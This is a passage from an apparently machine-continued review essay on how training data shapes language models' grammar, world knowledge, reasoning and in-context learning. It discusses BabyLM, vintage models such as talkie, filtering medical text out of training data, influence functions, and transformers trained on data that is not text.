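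Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026), in *Right Tool, Right Job*, report an even wider gap for French. Their model, which had 125 million weights and was trained on 92 million words, preferred the right sentence in 86 per cent of the pairs in a test of Quebec French grammar. On 2,200 EWoK questions, guessing would score between 47.9 and 52.1 per cent 95 times in 100 (50 per cent plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.25/2,200)). The model scored in that range after ordinary pretraining. The researchers report that it also did so when they added Wikipedia articles relevant to EWoK to the training text, and when they added French and English word pairs or retrieved passages to the prompt.

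The English models' scores are better evidence than this result, mainly because EWoK is an English test. Wasserman and Beauchemin expected a French model to score near chance on BabyLM's English tests. If the model was given the questions in English, its score reflects its poor English as well as its knowledge of the world. The version with the extra Wikipedia articles also scored just outside the range, at 52.3 per cent, in a separate comparison.

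### How grammar and knowledge grow with more text

Before BabyLM, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* that 10 to 100 million words were enough for a model to represent most of the grammatical and semantic features they tested. The model needed far more text to acquire the common-sense knowledge that ordinary language tasks require.

Grammar scores keep rising after 100 million words, but slowly. Renduchintala and Bhatia trained one GPT-2 design on samples of web text. It scored 74.8 per cent on BLiMP after training on 100 million tokens and 80.1 per cent after 10 billion. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, which learned from more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 84.2 per cent. Using 150,000 times as much text and a network more than 500 times as large added less than ten points.

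AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tracked both kinds of competence through the training of larger models in *From Language to Cognition*, a study of how well models predict activity in the brain's language areas. Formal competence developed early, while functional competence kept developing throughout training. This agrees with the BabyLM results and extends them to models of several sizes. But the order in which two skills appear doesn't show what caused either. Subject-verb agreement comes up in almost every sentence, while a particular fact about buckets may appear only a few times in a million words. A model that learned everything by the same process would therefore still learn the grammar first.

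Models also learn some parts of grammar later than others. Charpentier and colleagues had teams submit copies of their models from different points in training. BLiMP scores rose from the start. But when models had to put invented verbs such as "veed" into the past tense, their agreement with people's choices did not change for the first 10 to 50 million words, then began to improve.

In *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li limited the subject matter of the training text, not just its amount. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Models with fewer than 10 million weights, trained on these stories, could write several coherent paragraphs with almost perfect grammar. Eldan and Li also reported that the models showed some reasoning in their stories, such as working out what a character would do after losing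 a toy.

A very small network can therefore produce fluent and fairly sensible text if its training text covers a narrow enough range of subjects. That counts against the idea that BabyLM models do badly on knowledge only because they have too few weights. It also suggests that what a model can reason about depends on what its training text is about. A model trained on these stories would presumably not understand a contract. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already selected and simplified the material, so the small models benefited indirectly from a much larger body of writing.

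### Even grammar depends on what is in the text

Average scores on BLiMP hide large differences between constructions. Renduchintala and Bhatia's 100-million-token model chose the grammatical sentence only 37.2 per cent of the time in pairs such as "It's herself that Anna blames" (grammatical) and "It's herself that blames Anna" (ungrammatical). Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model tended to prefer the ungrammatical sentence. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights was trained on trillions of tokens and still scored only 49.6 per cent on the same construction.

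The researchers suspected that such sentences were too rare in web text. They replaced 1 per cent of the training tokens with passages written by a larger language model, which included about 3,000 examples of the construction, and retrained the small model. Its accuracy rose to 78.9 per cent. About 30 examples raised it to 72.3 per cent. When they added passages from the same language model that didn't target any construction, accuracy reached only 44.7 per cent, so the improvement came mainly from the examples.

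They repeated this for the other eight constructions on which the model scored lowest, and accuracy improved on seven. The exception involved pairs like "The women who admire Anna defend themselves" and "The women who admire Anna defend herself", where the pronoun must agree with "women" rather than the nearer noun, "Anna". Accuracy on these fell from 49 to 46 per cent despite the extra examples. A model with 124 million weights can therefore beat one with 70 billion on a particular construction, but it remains well behind on BLiMP as a whole.

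A model that scores low at this scale sometimes needs a few sentences of the right kind rather than more text in general. This is true of grammar as well as knowledge, which weakens the simple view that models learn grammar automatically from any text and that only their knowledge depends on which text they are trained on.

Small models can score much higher on questions about Chinese characters when their training supplies the missing knowledge directly. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that limited training text to 102 million words and included questions about the pronunciation and structure of characters. Four small models that the organisers trained on ordinary text scored between 50.7 and 52.5 on these questions. The winning team's model scored 91.6. Its training text included 6.76 million words of facts about characters,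 as well as rule-generated grammar examples, and the team also trained it to predict pronunciations.

The winning model could often tell that two characters sounded the same even when its training text had never paired them. It could work this out from what it had learned about each character's pronunciation. Its answers about which parts make up a character depended much more on whether the text had covered that character. Even a small model can therefore infer facts missing from its training text, but only when the recorded facts determine them. This knowledge of the writing system is narrow, though, and one could reasonably count some of it as linguistic form.

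### A reasoning test with misleading scores

BabyLM also includes entity tracking, a test that looks closer to reasoning. A text describes people putting objects into numbered boxes and taking them out, and the model has to give the highest probability to the correct contents of one box. There are five options, so guessing gives 20 per cent. Models in Yang and colleagues' September 2026 comparison scored from 16.6 to 29.4 per cent.

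The higher scores don't necessarily mean that a model can track anything. In *Augustinian BabyLM*, Bylinina (2026) found that models built to fill in hidden words scored about 42 per cent before any training. The scoring method favoured some options for their length and word frequency, and the scores fell as training removed this advantage. The models also did worst on texts with no moves and best on those with five, the reverse of what tracking would produce. Bylinina therefore excluded the test from her conclusions.

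Charpentier and colleagues had noticed that many models' entity-tracking scores start high, drop and then rise again. Bylinina's finding may explain the high start, at least for models of this kind. Other results are also hard to interpret as differences in reasoning. When Haller and colleagues switched from the standard text to their educational collection, the entity-tracking score fell from 34.8 to 14.7 per cent, which is worse than guessing. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), models trained on 10 million words from Britannica instead of the BabyLM text gained 17 to 22 points on entity tracking. Both collections are explanatory writing, so it would be odd if one made models better at tracking entities and the other made them worse.

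EWoK has problems too, although they seem less serious. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats both EWoK and entity tracking as supplementary because their scores appear noisier than those for grammar. In the French study, which used a different set of language questions, Wasserman and Beauchemin's model changed its score by 4.9 points when they retrained it on the same sentences in a different order. A difference of two or three points on such tests is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another. The 20-point difference between grammar and knowledge is much harder to dismiss, and it appears with several designs.

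### What a small collection of text leaves out

Models trained on a child's amount of text can prefer the grammatical sentence about as often as a network hundreds of times larger, yet have almost no ability to judge whether a full bucket is heavier than an empty one. This gap is strong evidence against the view that general abilities follow from grammar. It also fits Mahowald and colleagues' proposal that models learn formal competence more readily than functional competence from next-word prediction.

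Rothschild could reply that grammar is only part of the compact code he has in mind. A model that hasn't connected "full" with "heavy" doesn't yet know how to use those words, so child-scale models may not have learned enough of the language. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on his admission that learning a language can't be separated from learning about the world, so it does little to show that language matters more than content.

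The result doesn't establish the cultural explanation either, because a model trained on a child's amount of text is trained on less language as well as less recorded knowledge than a large language model, and its network is usually much smaller.

The size of the network seems to matter least. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* reports that four models, ranging from 58 million to 705 million weights and trained on 10 million words of BabyLM text, all scored between 50.1 and 51.0 per cent on EWoK. A larger network evidently can't make up for information that appears too rarely in the text. More weights might still help with 100 million words, where there is more to learn.

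Haller and colleagues come closer to separating the content from the amount of text. They kept the network and the amount of text (about 100 million words) the same, and their educational collection raised scores on EWoK, a test of world knowledge, from 51.8 to 55.7 per cent, while scores on BLiMP, a test of grammar, fell slightly. We would expect this if knowledge depends on the subject matter. But they averaged only two training runs for each collection and used a shortened version of the tests. At 10 million words, the gain on EWoK was only 0.7 points. Their collection also included 35 million words of TinyStories, so models trained on far more than 100 million words generated about a third of it.

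The amount of text may have an effect apart from the facts in it. The BabyLM organisers looked into testing models with only a prompt and no examples, instead of training them separately for each task. They gave up the idea because in-context learning did not develop reliably with so little text. They cite Olsson and colleagues, who found that the attention patterns needed for in-context learning appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At 1.3 tokens a word, even a BabyLM model trained on its text ten times over processes only about 1.3 billion tokens.

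In-context learning is a large part of what makes current models general. A child-scale model may lack it because it has seen too little language, too little content or too little structured data of any kind. Each of these shortages corresponds to a different one of the first three explanations of general abilities. BabyLM reduces all three together, so its results can't show which shortage is responsible.

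A better test would train a model on a very large amount of text about a very small world, such as 10 billion words of varied, fluent stories set entirely in one village, with no science, law or mathematics. If the model could learn unfamiliar tasks from examples in a prompt, that would suggest that general abilities come from language, or at least from structure, rather than from a broad stock of knowledge. If it wrote fluently but failed at tasks unrelated to village life, the cultural explanation would look stronger. The researchers would have to keep general methods of reasoning out of the stories, which would be difficult if a frontier model wrote them.

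### What children have besides words

A 13-year-old who has encountered roughly 100 million words can plan a journey, argue about whether a rule is fair and learn a new card game from a short explanation. That much language can be enough for a person to reason broadly, but only in combination with a child's other advantages. Children see and handle objects, try things out and ask questions, and they may have an innate language faculty or other inborn expectations that a randomly initialised network lacks. So if a text-only model fails at this scale, that doesn't show how much language contributes to a child's thinking.

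Charpentier and colleagues highlight a study by Askari and colleagues that tested whether models notice when someone breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, such as staying relevant. Models trained on 100 million words were better at this than models trained on less, but still fell well short of children.

Adding pictures has helped less than one might expect. BabyLM used to have a track for models that learned from text and images, but neither the 2024 entries nor the only 2025 entry beat the organisers' own models. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the track's design may partly explain this, since it made entrants rely on image features the organisers had computed in advance.

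Bylinina tried a simpler method. A language model normally starts with random numbers representing each word. For words that label something in a large set of pictures, she replaced the random numbers with ones that a vision network had calculated from the pictures. The vision networks she used had been trained without any text, so their numbers could not contain knowledge from language. The model was then trained on about 10 million words in the usual way.

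The pictures made no consistent difference to BLiMP or EWoK scores. They did help on a test of what objects are like, where all nine versions of the model improved, by an average of 1.3 points. Bylinina then wrote a more specific test with pairs such as "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green". The models that had started with pictures scored 2.2 to 2.9 points higher in three repetitions. But words with pictures also tended to be common, and when Bylinina compared nouns of similar frequency, those with pictures gained no more than those without. It is therefore unclear how the pictures helped.

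The gains are small, but labelled pictures are a very poor substitute for a child's experience. They can show that cucumbers are green, but not that a full bucket is hard to lift or spills when someone runs with it. The feedback in BabyLM's 2025 track for learning from feedback was also only a partial substitute for conversation. In the winning entry, the small model continued a story and a larger language model scored the result for coherence, readability and creativity. Models in that track generally did worse than those trained on text alone. No BabyLM model has yet learned from anything like a child's combination of seeing, acting and talking, so we can't tell how much of the gap in knowledge that combination would close.

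## What changes when the language stays the same and the content differs

Models trained on only as much text as a child encounters lack both language and recorded knowledge, so either lack could explain their failures. A better comparison would train two models on the same large amount of English about different things. The closest attempts suggest that what the text is about strongly affects a model's knowledge but has little effect on its command of English. There is also some evidence that models learn methods of reasoning from text, but this is harder to test because a developer can remove a subject from a collection of text much more easily than a way of thinking.

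### A model whose text ends in 1930

A vintage language model learns only from text written before a chosen date. In *Introducing talkie*, Nick Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest one they knew of. Talkie has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose that date because American copyright has expired on works published before then.

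The researchers also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie with the same architecture on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Because the two networks were the same size and used the same amount of computing power, they processed about the same number of tokens. Talkie scored similarly to the twin on language understanding and numeracy, but lower on knowledge. Some of the knowledge questions were about things that didn't exist in 1930, and the gap roughly halved when the researchers removed those questions.

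A few impossible questions can greatly widen a gap like this. Suppose a tenth of the questions concern events after 1930, and the twin gets 60 per cent of them right while talkie guesses and gets 25 per cent. These questions add 0.1 × 35 = 3.5 points to the gap. If the twin is also 4 points better on all the others, those add 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points, for a total of 7.1. Without the impossible questions, the gap is 4 points. The real figures may be quite different, but the date of the text clearly explains a good part of talkie's disadvantage. The rest concerns facts that people could have written down by 1930 but that talkie learned less well or not at all.

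The chat version of talkie writes fluently about a world that no longer exists. When someone asked it to describe 2026, it predicted railways across Europe and steamships that take ten days between London and New York, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*.

### Python for a model that predates computers

Levine and colleagues also tested whether vintage models could learn to program from examples. They used HumanEval, a set of short problems in the programming language Python, and put a few other Python functions in the prompt. A model got credit for a problem if it solved it at least once in 100 attempts. This is a generous standard. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of getting credit is

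1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

so a model that succeeds only one time in a hundred still has a 63 per cent chance.

The vintage models nevertheless did far worse than the modern ones, which were trained on web text that includes code. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to a program in the prompt. In the most interesting one, Talkie was given a program that encodes text by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the program that decodes it. With the letters numbered from a = 0 to z = 25, the encoding program calculates (x + 5) mod 26, the remainder after dividing x + 5 by 26. The letter y, number 24, becomes 29 mod 26 = 3, which is d. Talkie copied this program and changed the plus to a minus, so that d becomes (3 − 5) mod 26 = 24, which is y.

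Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but talkie was told in plain English that the new program should decode what the first one had encoded, and a model that mostly copies could find the right change given enough attempts. Even if talkie did understand inverse functions, it would have learned about ciphers and subtraction from the old books it was trained on, and the notation was in the prompt.

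The vintage models improve slowly on this test as they get larger, so a much larger one might do well. So far, a good command of English, basic numeracy and a few examples have not been enough for programming. This is limited evidence, because a person from 1930 who saw a few Python functions and no manual would also find the test hard. The test also can't separate the twin's knowledge of Python's rules from its knowledge of programmers' methods, both of which it got from code on the web.

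### Old prose and modern tests

The comparison assumes that talkie and its twin learned the same language, but written English has changed since 1930, and the usual tests are in modern English. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, for about two and a half passes over 54 billion tokens of text written between 1700 and 1913. Nearly 98 per cent of this text comes from digitised books in Harvard's library.

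The researchers compared it with talkie, three smaller vintage models made by others, and two modern models, GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-4B. ARC has multiple-choice school science questions, in an easy and a hard set. In HellaSwag, the model must choose which of several endings best continues a description, often of an everyday activity. The last column of the table shows scores on HellaSwag questions that they had rewritten in older prose.

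| Model | Training text | Weights (billions) | ARC, easy (%) | ARC, hard (%) | HellaSwag (%) | HellaSwag in older prose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.34 | 33.9 | 22.9 | 28.2 | – |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.22 | 30.3 | 22.0 | 25.9 | – |
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.29 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
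| Talkie | up to 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | up to 2019 | 1.55 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 | 54.0 |

Talkie did better than GPT-2 XL on school science, although its training text ends almost ninety years earlier. Talkie also has more than eight times as many weights, so its higher score doesn't show that old text is better. A lot of school science was already in print by 1930, and a large model can evidently learn a fair amount of it from text of that age. The smallest vintage models scored little better than the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the size of the model and the amount of text matter as well as the date.

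To separate the effect of old subjects from that of old prose, Luo and colleagues first removed the HellaSwag questions that required modern knowledge. Scores barely changed on the remaining 5,362, which covered subjects like cooking, fishing and family life. The researchers then had a language model rewrite questions as if they came from around 1800, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth", and kept 2,048 of them. Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie fell from 15 points on the timeless questions in modern English to 1.7 points on the rewritten ones. The two leads aren't exactly comparable, because the rewritten set is smaller and some questions may have become easier or harder. Still, most of the gap on this test seems to come from the style of the English rather than from the models' knowledge of subjects like cooking.

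This complicates the vintage comparison, because style is part of linguistic form, which was supposed to stay the same. The wording of the knowledge questions could also explain some of talkie's remaining disadvantage on them.

Style can work in a vintage model's favour too. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. When it scored models by the probabilities they gave to possible answers, talkie did best in every category. Modern models sometimes did worse than chance at filling gaps in period text, because they gave higher probabilities to answers that sounded modern. But a model trained only on a period's writing can match its style without knowing much about the period. In another set of results, talkie's base model scored only 20.3 per cent on knowledge questions, against 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 94.4 for Kimi K3. Those two are far stronger models in general,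 so the date of the training text can't be the main reason for the gap. Qwen2.5 7B, a modern model with about half of talkie's weights, scored 25.5 per cent.

### Scanning errors, leaks and subject matter

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) object in *Time Machine Experiments* that no available model differs from a vintage one only in its cut-off date. Talkie and its twin come closer than most pairs, but they also differ in the quality of their training text.

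Nobody published digitally in 1930, so software had to read all of talkie's text from scanned pages. A page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* comes out with stray symbols in the middle of words and half of some sentences missing. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary scans reached 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same computing power. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 68 per cent. Scanning errors therefore probably account for some of talkie's disadvantage, as Levine and colleagues suspect. They also suspect differences in subject matter, since patents and court cases cover different topics from web pages.

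Leaked modern text would have the opposite effect and make talkie look better than it should. A book from 1925 might have a preface from a 1960 edition, and a library may date every volume of a journal to the year the journal began. Talkie can identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some details about the Second World War and the United Nations.

Luo and colleagues' results suggest that such leaks are rare. They asked the models about 1,744 historical events and, by their more lenient standard, counted an answer as correct if it added accurate information about the event. Talkie's chat version answered correctly for 53.3 per cent of the events before its cut-off and 0.9 per cent (about nine) of the 1,025 events after it. That is too few to explain why talkie matched its twin on language and numeracy, though this test would not show whether ideas or habits of expression had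 leaked.

The same test can also underestimate what a model has learned. Talkie's base model got only 8.8 per cent of the earlier events right. The chat version had the same pretraining, plus extra training on question-and-answer pairs made from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias, with Claude models as judge and conversation partner. Some of its higher score could come from new knowledge, but most of it probably comes from learning to answer questions, which the base model had never been trained to do.

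### The culture that talkie keeps

Even with perfect scans and no leaks, the comparison would still be between two cultural records. By 1930 people had written down Euclid's proofs, double-entry bookkeeping, Newton's mechanics, the theory of evolution and several centuries of legal argument. Talkie's training text lacks facts from after 1930 and some newer methods, such as programming, but it includes most of the methods that school subjects rely on.

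Talkie's numeracy doesn't favour language over culture. Talkie should do about as well as its twin if a model needs only language to work with numbers, but also if it needs recorded methods of arithmetic, because those methods are much older than 1930. The result does show that these abilities don't depend on the web in particular, which nearly every other large model learned from.

A larger vintage model would not solve this problem, although it could show how much of talkie's weakness is due to its size. Levine and colleagues planned to release one in the summer of 2026 that would be about as capable as GPT-3, and estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text. They do not seem to have released it by early October. In September, the project's website still described it as a plan, and Yakura and colleagues called the 13-billion-weight talkie one of the largest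 models of its kind. Larger models would also allow better attempts to rediscover later science, such as general relativity, but those attempts would test whether models can go beyond the human record.

### Training without medicine

A more direct experiment removes a single subject from one modern collection of text. Rathi and Radford (2026) did this with medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They wanted to find out whether developers could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, and they used medicine as a stand-in because small models know too little about weapons to test. The experiment is just as useful here because the model still learns from English text about nearly every other subject.

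Researchers trained a classifier to pick out medical words and phrases in web text chosen for its educational value. They then trained language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on this text. In one version of the experiment, the models could see the medical terms but were not trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder also replaced the terms, so the models could not see them either.

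Filtering words worked much better than deleting whole documents. A document on one subject can contain useful passages on another, as when an article on growing lettuce includes a few lines about food poisoning. Rathi and Radford mention a similar case from 2019, when GPT-2 learned some basic French from French phrases scattered through English documents.

They measured the effect by asking how much computing power an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well:

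slowdown = C / C₀

The slowdown is C/C₀, where C is the computing power used to train the filtered model and C₀ is what an unfiltered model needs to reach the same prediction error on medical text. For the largest model, replacing medical words gave a slowdown of over 7,000, meaning that an unfiltered model would have predicted medical text equally well with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Deleting documents gave a slowdown of only about 30. Both slowdowns grew with model size, so larger models did not make up for the missing text by inferring its content from the rest.

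The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their biology scores fell slightly, and the researchers found no loss in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects. When a language model graded written answers to health questions, those from the models with word-level filtering scored three to four times lower for relevance and coherence, and ten to twenty times lower for correctness. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and others were well written but completely wrong. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on instructions unrelated to health.

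This is good evidence that knowledge of a subject depends on text about that subject. The filtered models were trained on plenty of English text, including a lot of biology, but could not learn medicine from it. The result also counts against the strong version of the view that any structured data is enough, since the remaining text was highly structured. But the models were small, and a larger model with better reasoning might infer more from biology and chemistry.

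We can learn less about methods from this result. A filter that removes medical words removes both the fact that a stiff neck can be a sign of meningitis and examples of doctors checking for the most dangerous cause first. We can't tell which loss did more damage. A follow-up could give the filtered model a page of medical facts in the prompt and a patient to diagnose. If it did as well as an unfiltered model with the same page, it would have lost only the facts and learned its methods elsewhere. This would need a larger model than Rathi and Radford's, because a model with 1.8 billion weights is unlikely to diagnose anyone reliably, whether or not its training data was filtered.

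The largest filtered models could tell medical words from other words almost as well as unfiltered ones, but they had difficulty telling neurology from infectious disease. This suggests that filtering left them able to detect that the subject was unfamiliar, but not how it is organised. When the researchers later trained the filtered models on medical articles, the larger ones needed less extra training, as a share of their pretraining, to catch up with an unfiltered model. General training may have made medicine easier to learn, even though it had not taught them any.

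The choice of training text also mattered before any filtering. In early experiments, Rathi and Radford used the standard version of FineWeb, and even their largest models did poorly on the relevant tests, so they switched to its educational subset. Both are web text, and the subset differs from the rest mainly in that it contains more explanation.

### Following an answer back to a method

No one has yet removed a method from training data the way Rathi and Radford removed medicine. The best evidence on methods comes from estimates of which training documents a model relied on. Ruis and colleagues found that the influential documents for mathematical questions often showed a procedure but almost never the answer. How far we can trust these estimates depends on how they were made.

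Ideally, one would remove a document, train the whole model again and see how the answer changed. That is far too expensive to do for millions of documents, so Ruis and colleagues used an approximation called an influence function:

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

θ is the model's weights, x is a training document, L is the model's error on that document, and f is the log-probability of the answer. ∇ means the slope with respect to the weights, so ∇L describes how training on the document would change the weights, and ∇f describes how changing the weights would change the answer's log-probability. H measures how strongly the rest of the training data resists each change to the weights.

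Suppose a model has a single weight, and raising it slightly lowers the error on the document at a rate of 2, so ∇L = −2, and raises the log-probability of the answer at a rate of 1, so ∇f = 1. If H = 4, the influence is −1 × 1/4 × (−2) = 0.5, which means the document has multiplied the probability of the answer by e⁰·⁵, or about 1.65. With billions of weights, nobody can calculate H exactly, so the researchers estimated it and ignored some parts of the network.

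The most important result for this question is that documents that raised the probability of a correct slope calculation tended to do the same for slopes with other numbers. This held for three of the four combinations of model and type of problem. Factual questions each relied on their own set of documents. This is what we would expect if models learn methods as well as facts, since an explanation of how to calculate a slope applies to any slope, while the height of Mount Everest answers only one question. For most of the slope questions, several of the 100 most influential documents, out of 5 million, contained the procedure.

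The models also depended less on any single document when solving mathematics problems than when recalling facts. That makes it harder to argue that they were repeating similar solutions they had memorised.

Ruis and colleagues checked the method by removing influential documents and retraining. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random. But they ran this check only on the small collection used for a later stage of training, so the estimates for pretraining remain unconfirmed. Problems also shared influential documents only with others of the same type, so this sharing doesn't explain how a model handles an unfamiliar type. To explain that, we would want to find documents that help with many kinds of reasoning.

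Later work only partly supports the contrast between facts and methods. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cites research by Wang and colleagues that also found something like memorisation behind knowledge and something like generalisation behind reasoning. But recalling a fact can rely on general patterns too. The paper also cites Chang and colleagues, who found influential documents that support a fact without stating it. For example, a text about other countries' capitals might teach a model that the answer to "What is the capital of" is a city.

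The same paper warns against reading too much into these studies. An ability that a model barely has is hard to trace, because a score near chance contains little information. Instead of filtering the training data, some researchers train a finished model to forget something, but the model may recover it from other facts or lose related knowledge that it should have kept. Filtering before training avoids the recovery problem, which makes Rathi and Radford's results more convincing than most studies of forgetting.

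### Code, mathematics and worked reasoning

Code is the kind of text most likely to teach reasoning in general. A program that finds a slope has to include every step in order, which people writing in English often don't do. Ruis and colleagues found that code was much more common among the most influential documents for their mathematical questions than in the training data as a whole. But this was true both of the documents that most raised the probability of the answer and of those that most lowered it. Code evidently affects the answers, but adding more of it would not necessarily improve them.

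Talkie was trained on text without code, and its twin on web text that included code. The twin was far better at Python but only about as good as talkie at numeracy, so code doesn't seem necessary for elementary work with numbers, though it may help with harder mathematics.

Training identical models with and without code would give better evidence than either of these results, but it would leave the main question open. Code records human methods, but it is also highly regular, with nested brackets and names that recur many lines apart. If training on code improved reasoning in other subjects, that result would fit both the cultural explanation and the view that any structured data would do. A third model, trained on artificial programs with the same regularities but no useful purpose, would help distinguish the two. If the cultural explanation is right, those programs should help much less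 than real ones.

Worked reasoning is easier to classify as cultural content, and its effects are sometimes visible in a single word. Reasoning models often write "wait" before they correct themselves, while published solutions usually leave out false starts. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracked this habit through the training of OLMo-3, a language model. The model used the word at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during pretraining, and 4.03 times after a middle stage of training that included step-by-step reasoning examples. Other models whose pretraining text already contained such examples reached similar rates before any further training.

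The evidence is observational, so another change at the same stage could have contributed. A model can also write "wait" without checking anything. But the timing suggests that models learn at least the outward form of self-correction from examples, and not simply by being fluent in English. The examples often come from other language models, so it is hard to tell how much of the habit originally came from people.

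*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) describes how such examples teach a model ways of working as well as answers, including how to break a problem into parts, how to express doubt and when to stop. A small number of examples can produce strong reasoning, but only if the model already has the underlying skill from earlier training. That fits talkie's results in Python, where it could change a sign after seeing a handful of examples, but those examples could not replace the millions of programs its twin was trained on.

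## In-context learning and world models learned from data that are not language

Networks can acquire two abilities often associated with large language models without training on text. Networks trained only on numbers or DNA can learn a new rule from examples in the prompt, and networks trained only on lists of game moves can keep track of a board they have never been shown. Both findings support the view that other structured data can teach a network some of what text teaches it. However, a network can predict its data very accurately without learning the structure behind them, and none of these networks can do much with kinds of data it wasn't trained on.

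### Fitting a new rule to examples

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on sequences of numbers and no text. For each sequence, a program picked a new linear function, which multiplies each number in the input by a fixed multiplier and adds up the results. The sequence alternated between inputs and the function's outputs for them. The transformer had to predict each output from its input and the earlier pairs.

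Here is a small case in which each input has two numbers:

(1, 2) → 1

(2, 1) → 5

(4, 3) → ?

If the multipliers are a and b, the first example gives a + 2b = 1 and the second gives 2a + b = 5. Only a = 3 and b = −1 satisfy both, so the missing output is 4 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 9. The first example alone would also fit a = 1 and b = 0, which would give an output of 4.

Each input in the experiment had 20 numbers, so it took 20 examples to determine all the multipliers. The researchers scaled the error so that a network that always answered zero would have an error of 1. Their transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the best possible method for this problem, has no error after 20 or more examples.

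The transformer could not have achieved this by memorizing functions from its training. Its training included 32 million functions, but the closest match would still have given an error of about 0.2. It must have learned a method for fitting linear functions, although the method was not completely general, since the error after 40 examples rose to 0.58 when the researchers tripled the numbers in the inputs. Other transformers trained in the same way learned to fit more complicated functions, including decision trees. The transformer trained on decision trees made smaller errors than two standard methods.

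In-context learning therefore needs neither language nor recorded culture. But the analogy to language models is weak, because every training sequence here was an exercise in learning from examples. Language models learn from examples even though web text is not arranged as such exercises.

### Bursts and rare items

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the features of ordinary data that could explain in-context learning. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, which the transformer received only as shapes. Each training sequence showed eight pictures of characters, each followed by its numerical label, and then a ninth picture whose label the transformer had to predict.

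In most of the experiments, a character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels. In some sequences, which the researchers called bursty, the ninth character had also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could instead find the label earlier in the sequence. To see which strategy it had learned, they tested it on two characters that were not in its training data, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random in each sequence. Memorised labels were useless on this test, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

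In-context learning improved as the share of bursty sequences rose. The network also needed many characters, each of them rare. Raising the number from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning, and so did a further increase to 12,800, which the researchers made by rotating and mirroring the pictures. Memorising is an efficient strategy for 100 common characters but works less well for thousands that the network seldom sees. In-context learning also improved when a character could have several labels but kept one of them within a sequence, much as "bank" usually keeps one meaning throughout an article.

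These networks tended either to memorise labels or to look back, and lost one ability as they gained the other. Large language models do both. Chan and colleagues got both from a single network by making some characters much more common than others, according to the formula

p(x) ∝ 1/x^α

where x is a character's rank, from 1 for the most common, and α sets how uneven the frequencies are. With α = 1 and 12,800 characters, the ten most common make up about 29 per cent of all appearances, while the 10,000th accounts for about one in 100,000. The network memorised the most common characters and looked back for unfamiliar ones. Word frequencies in natural languages follow roughly the same formula, with α close to 1.

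The properties that mattered are therefore found in text, but they have little to do with grammar or the knowledge the text contains. For example, the name of a minor character in a novel may appear thirty times in one chapter and in almost no other book. The faces a person sees in a day could cluster in the same way, and Chan and colleagues expect to find these properties in many kinds of natural data. The network's design also mattered. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward, never did better than chance when trained on the same sequences.

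### How a network copies from its context

Researchers have traced a simple form of in-context learning to induction heads, a type of attention head in transformers. Each transformer layer has several attention heads, which compute attention separately. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. For example, after the sequence K, 7, M, 2, K, it raises the probability of 7.

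*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) breaks this down into steps. In an early layer, a head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies that token's identity. The position that holds 7 now records that K preceded it. In a later layer, the induction head at the final K attends to the position that records a preceding K and copies its token, 7, to the output. The mechanism works for pairs that never appeared in training because it depends on matching symbols, not on what they mean.

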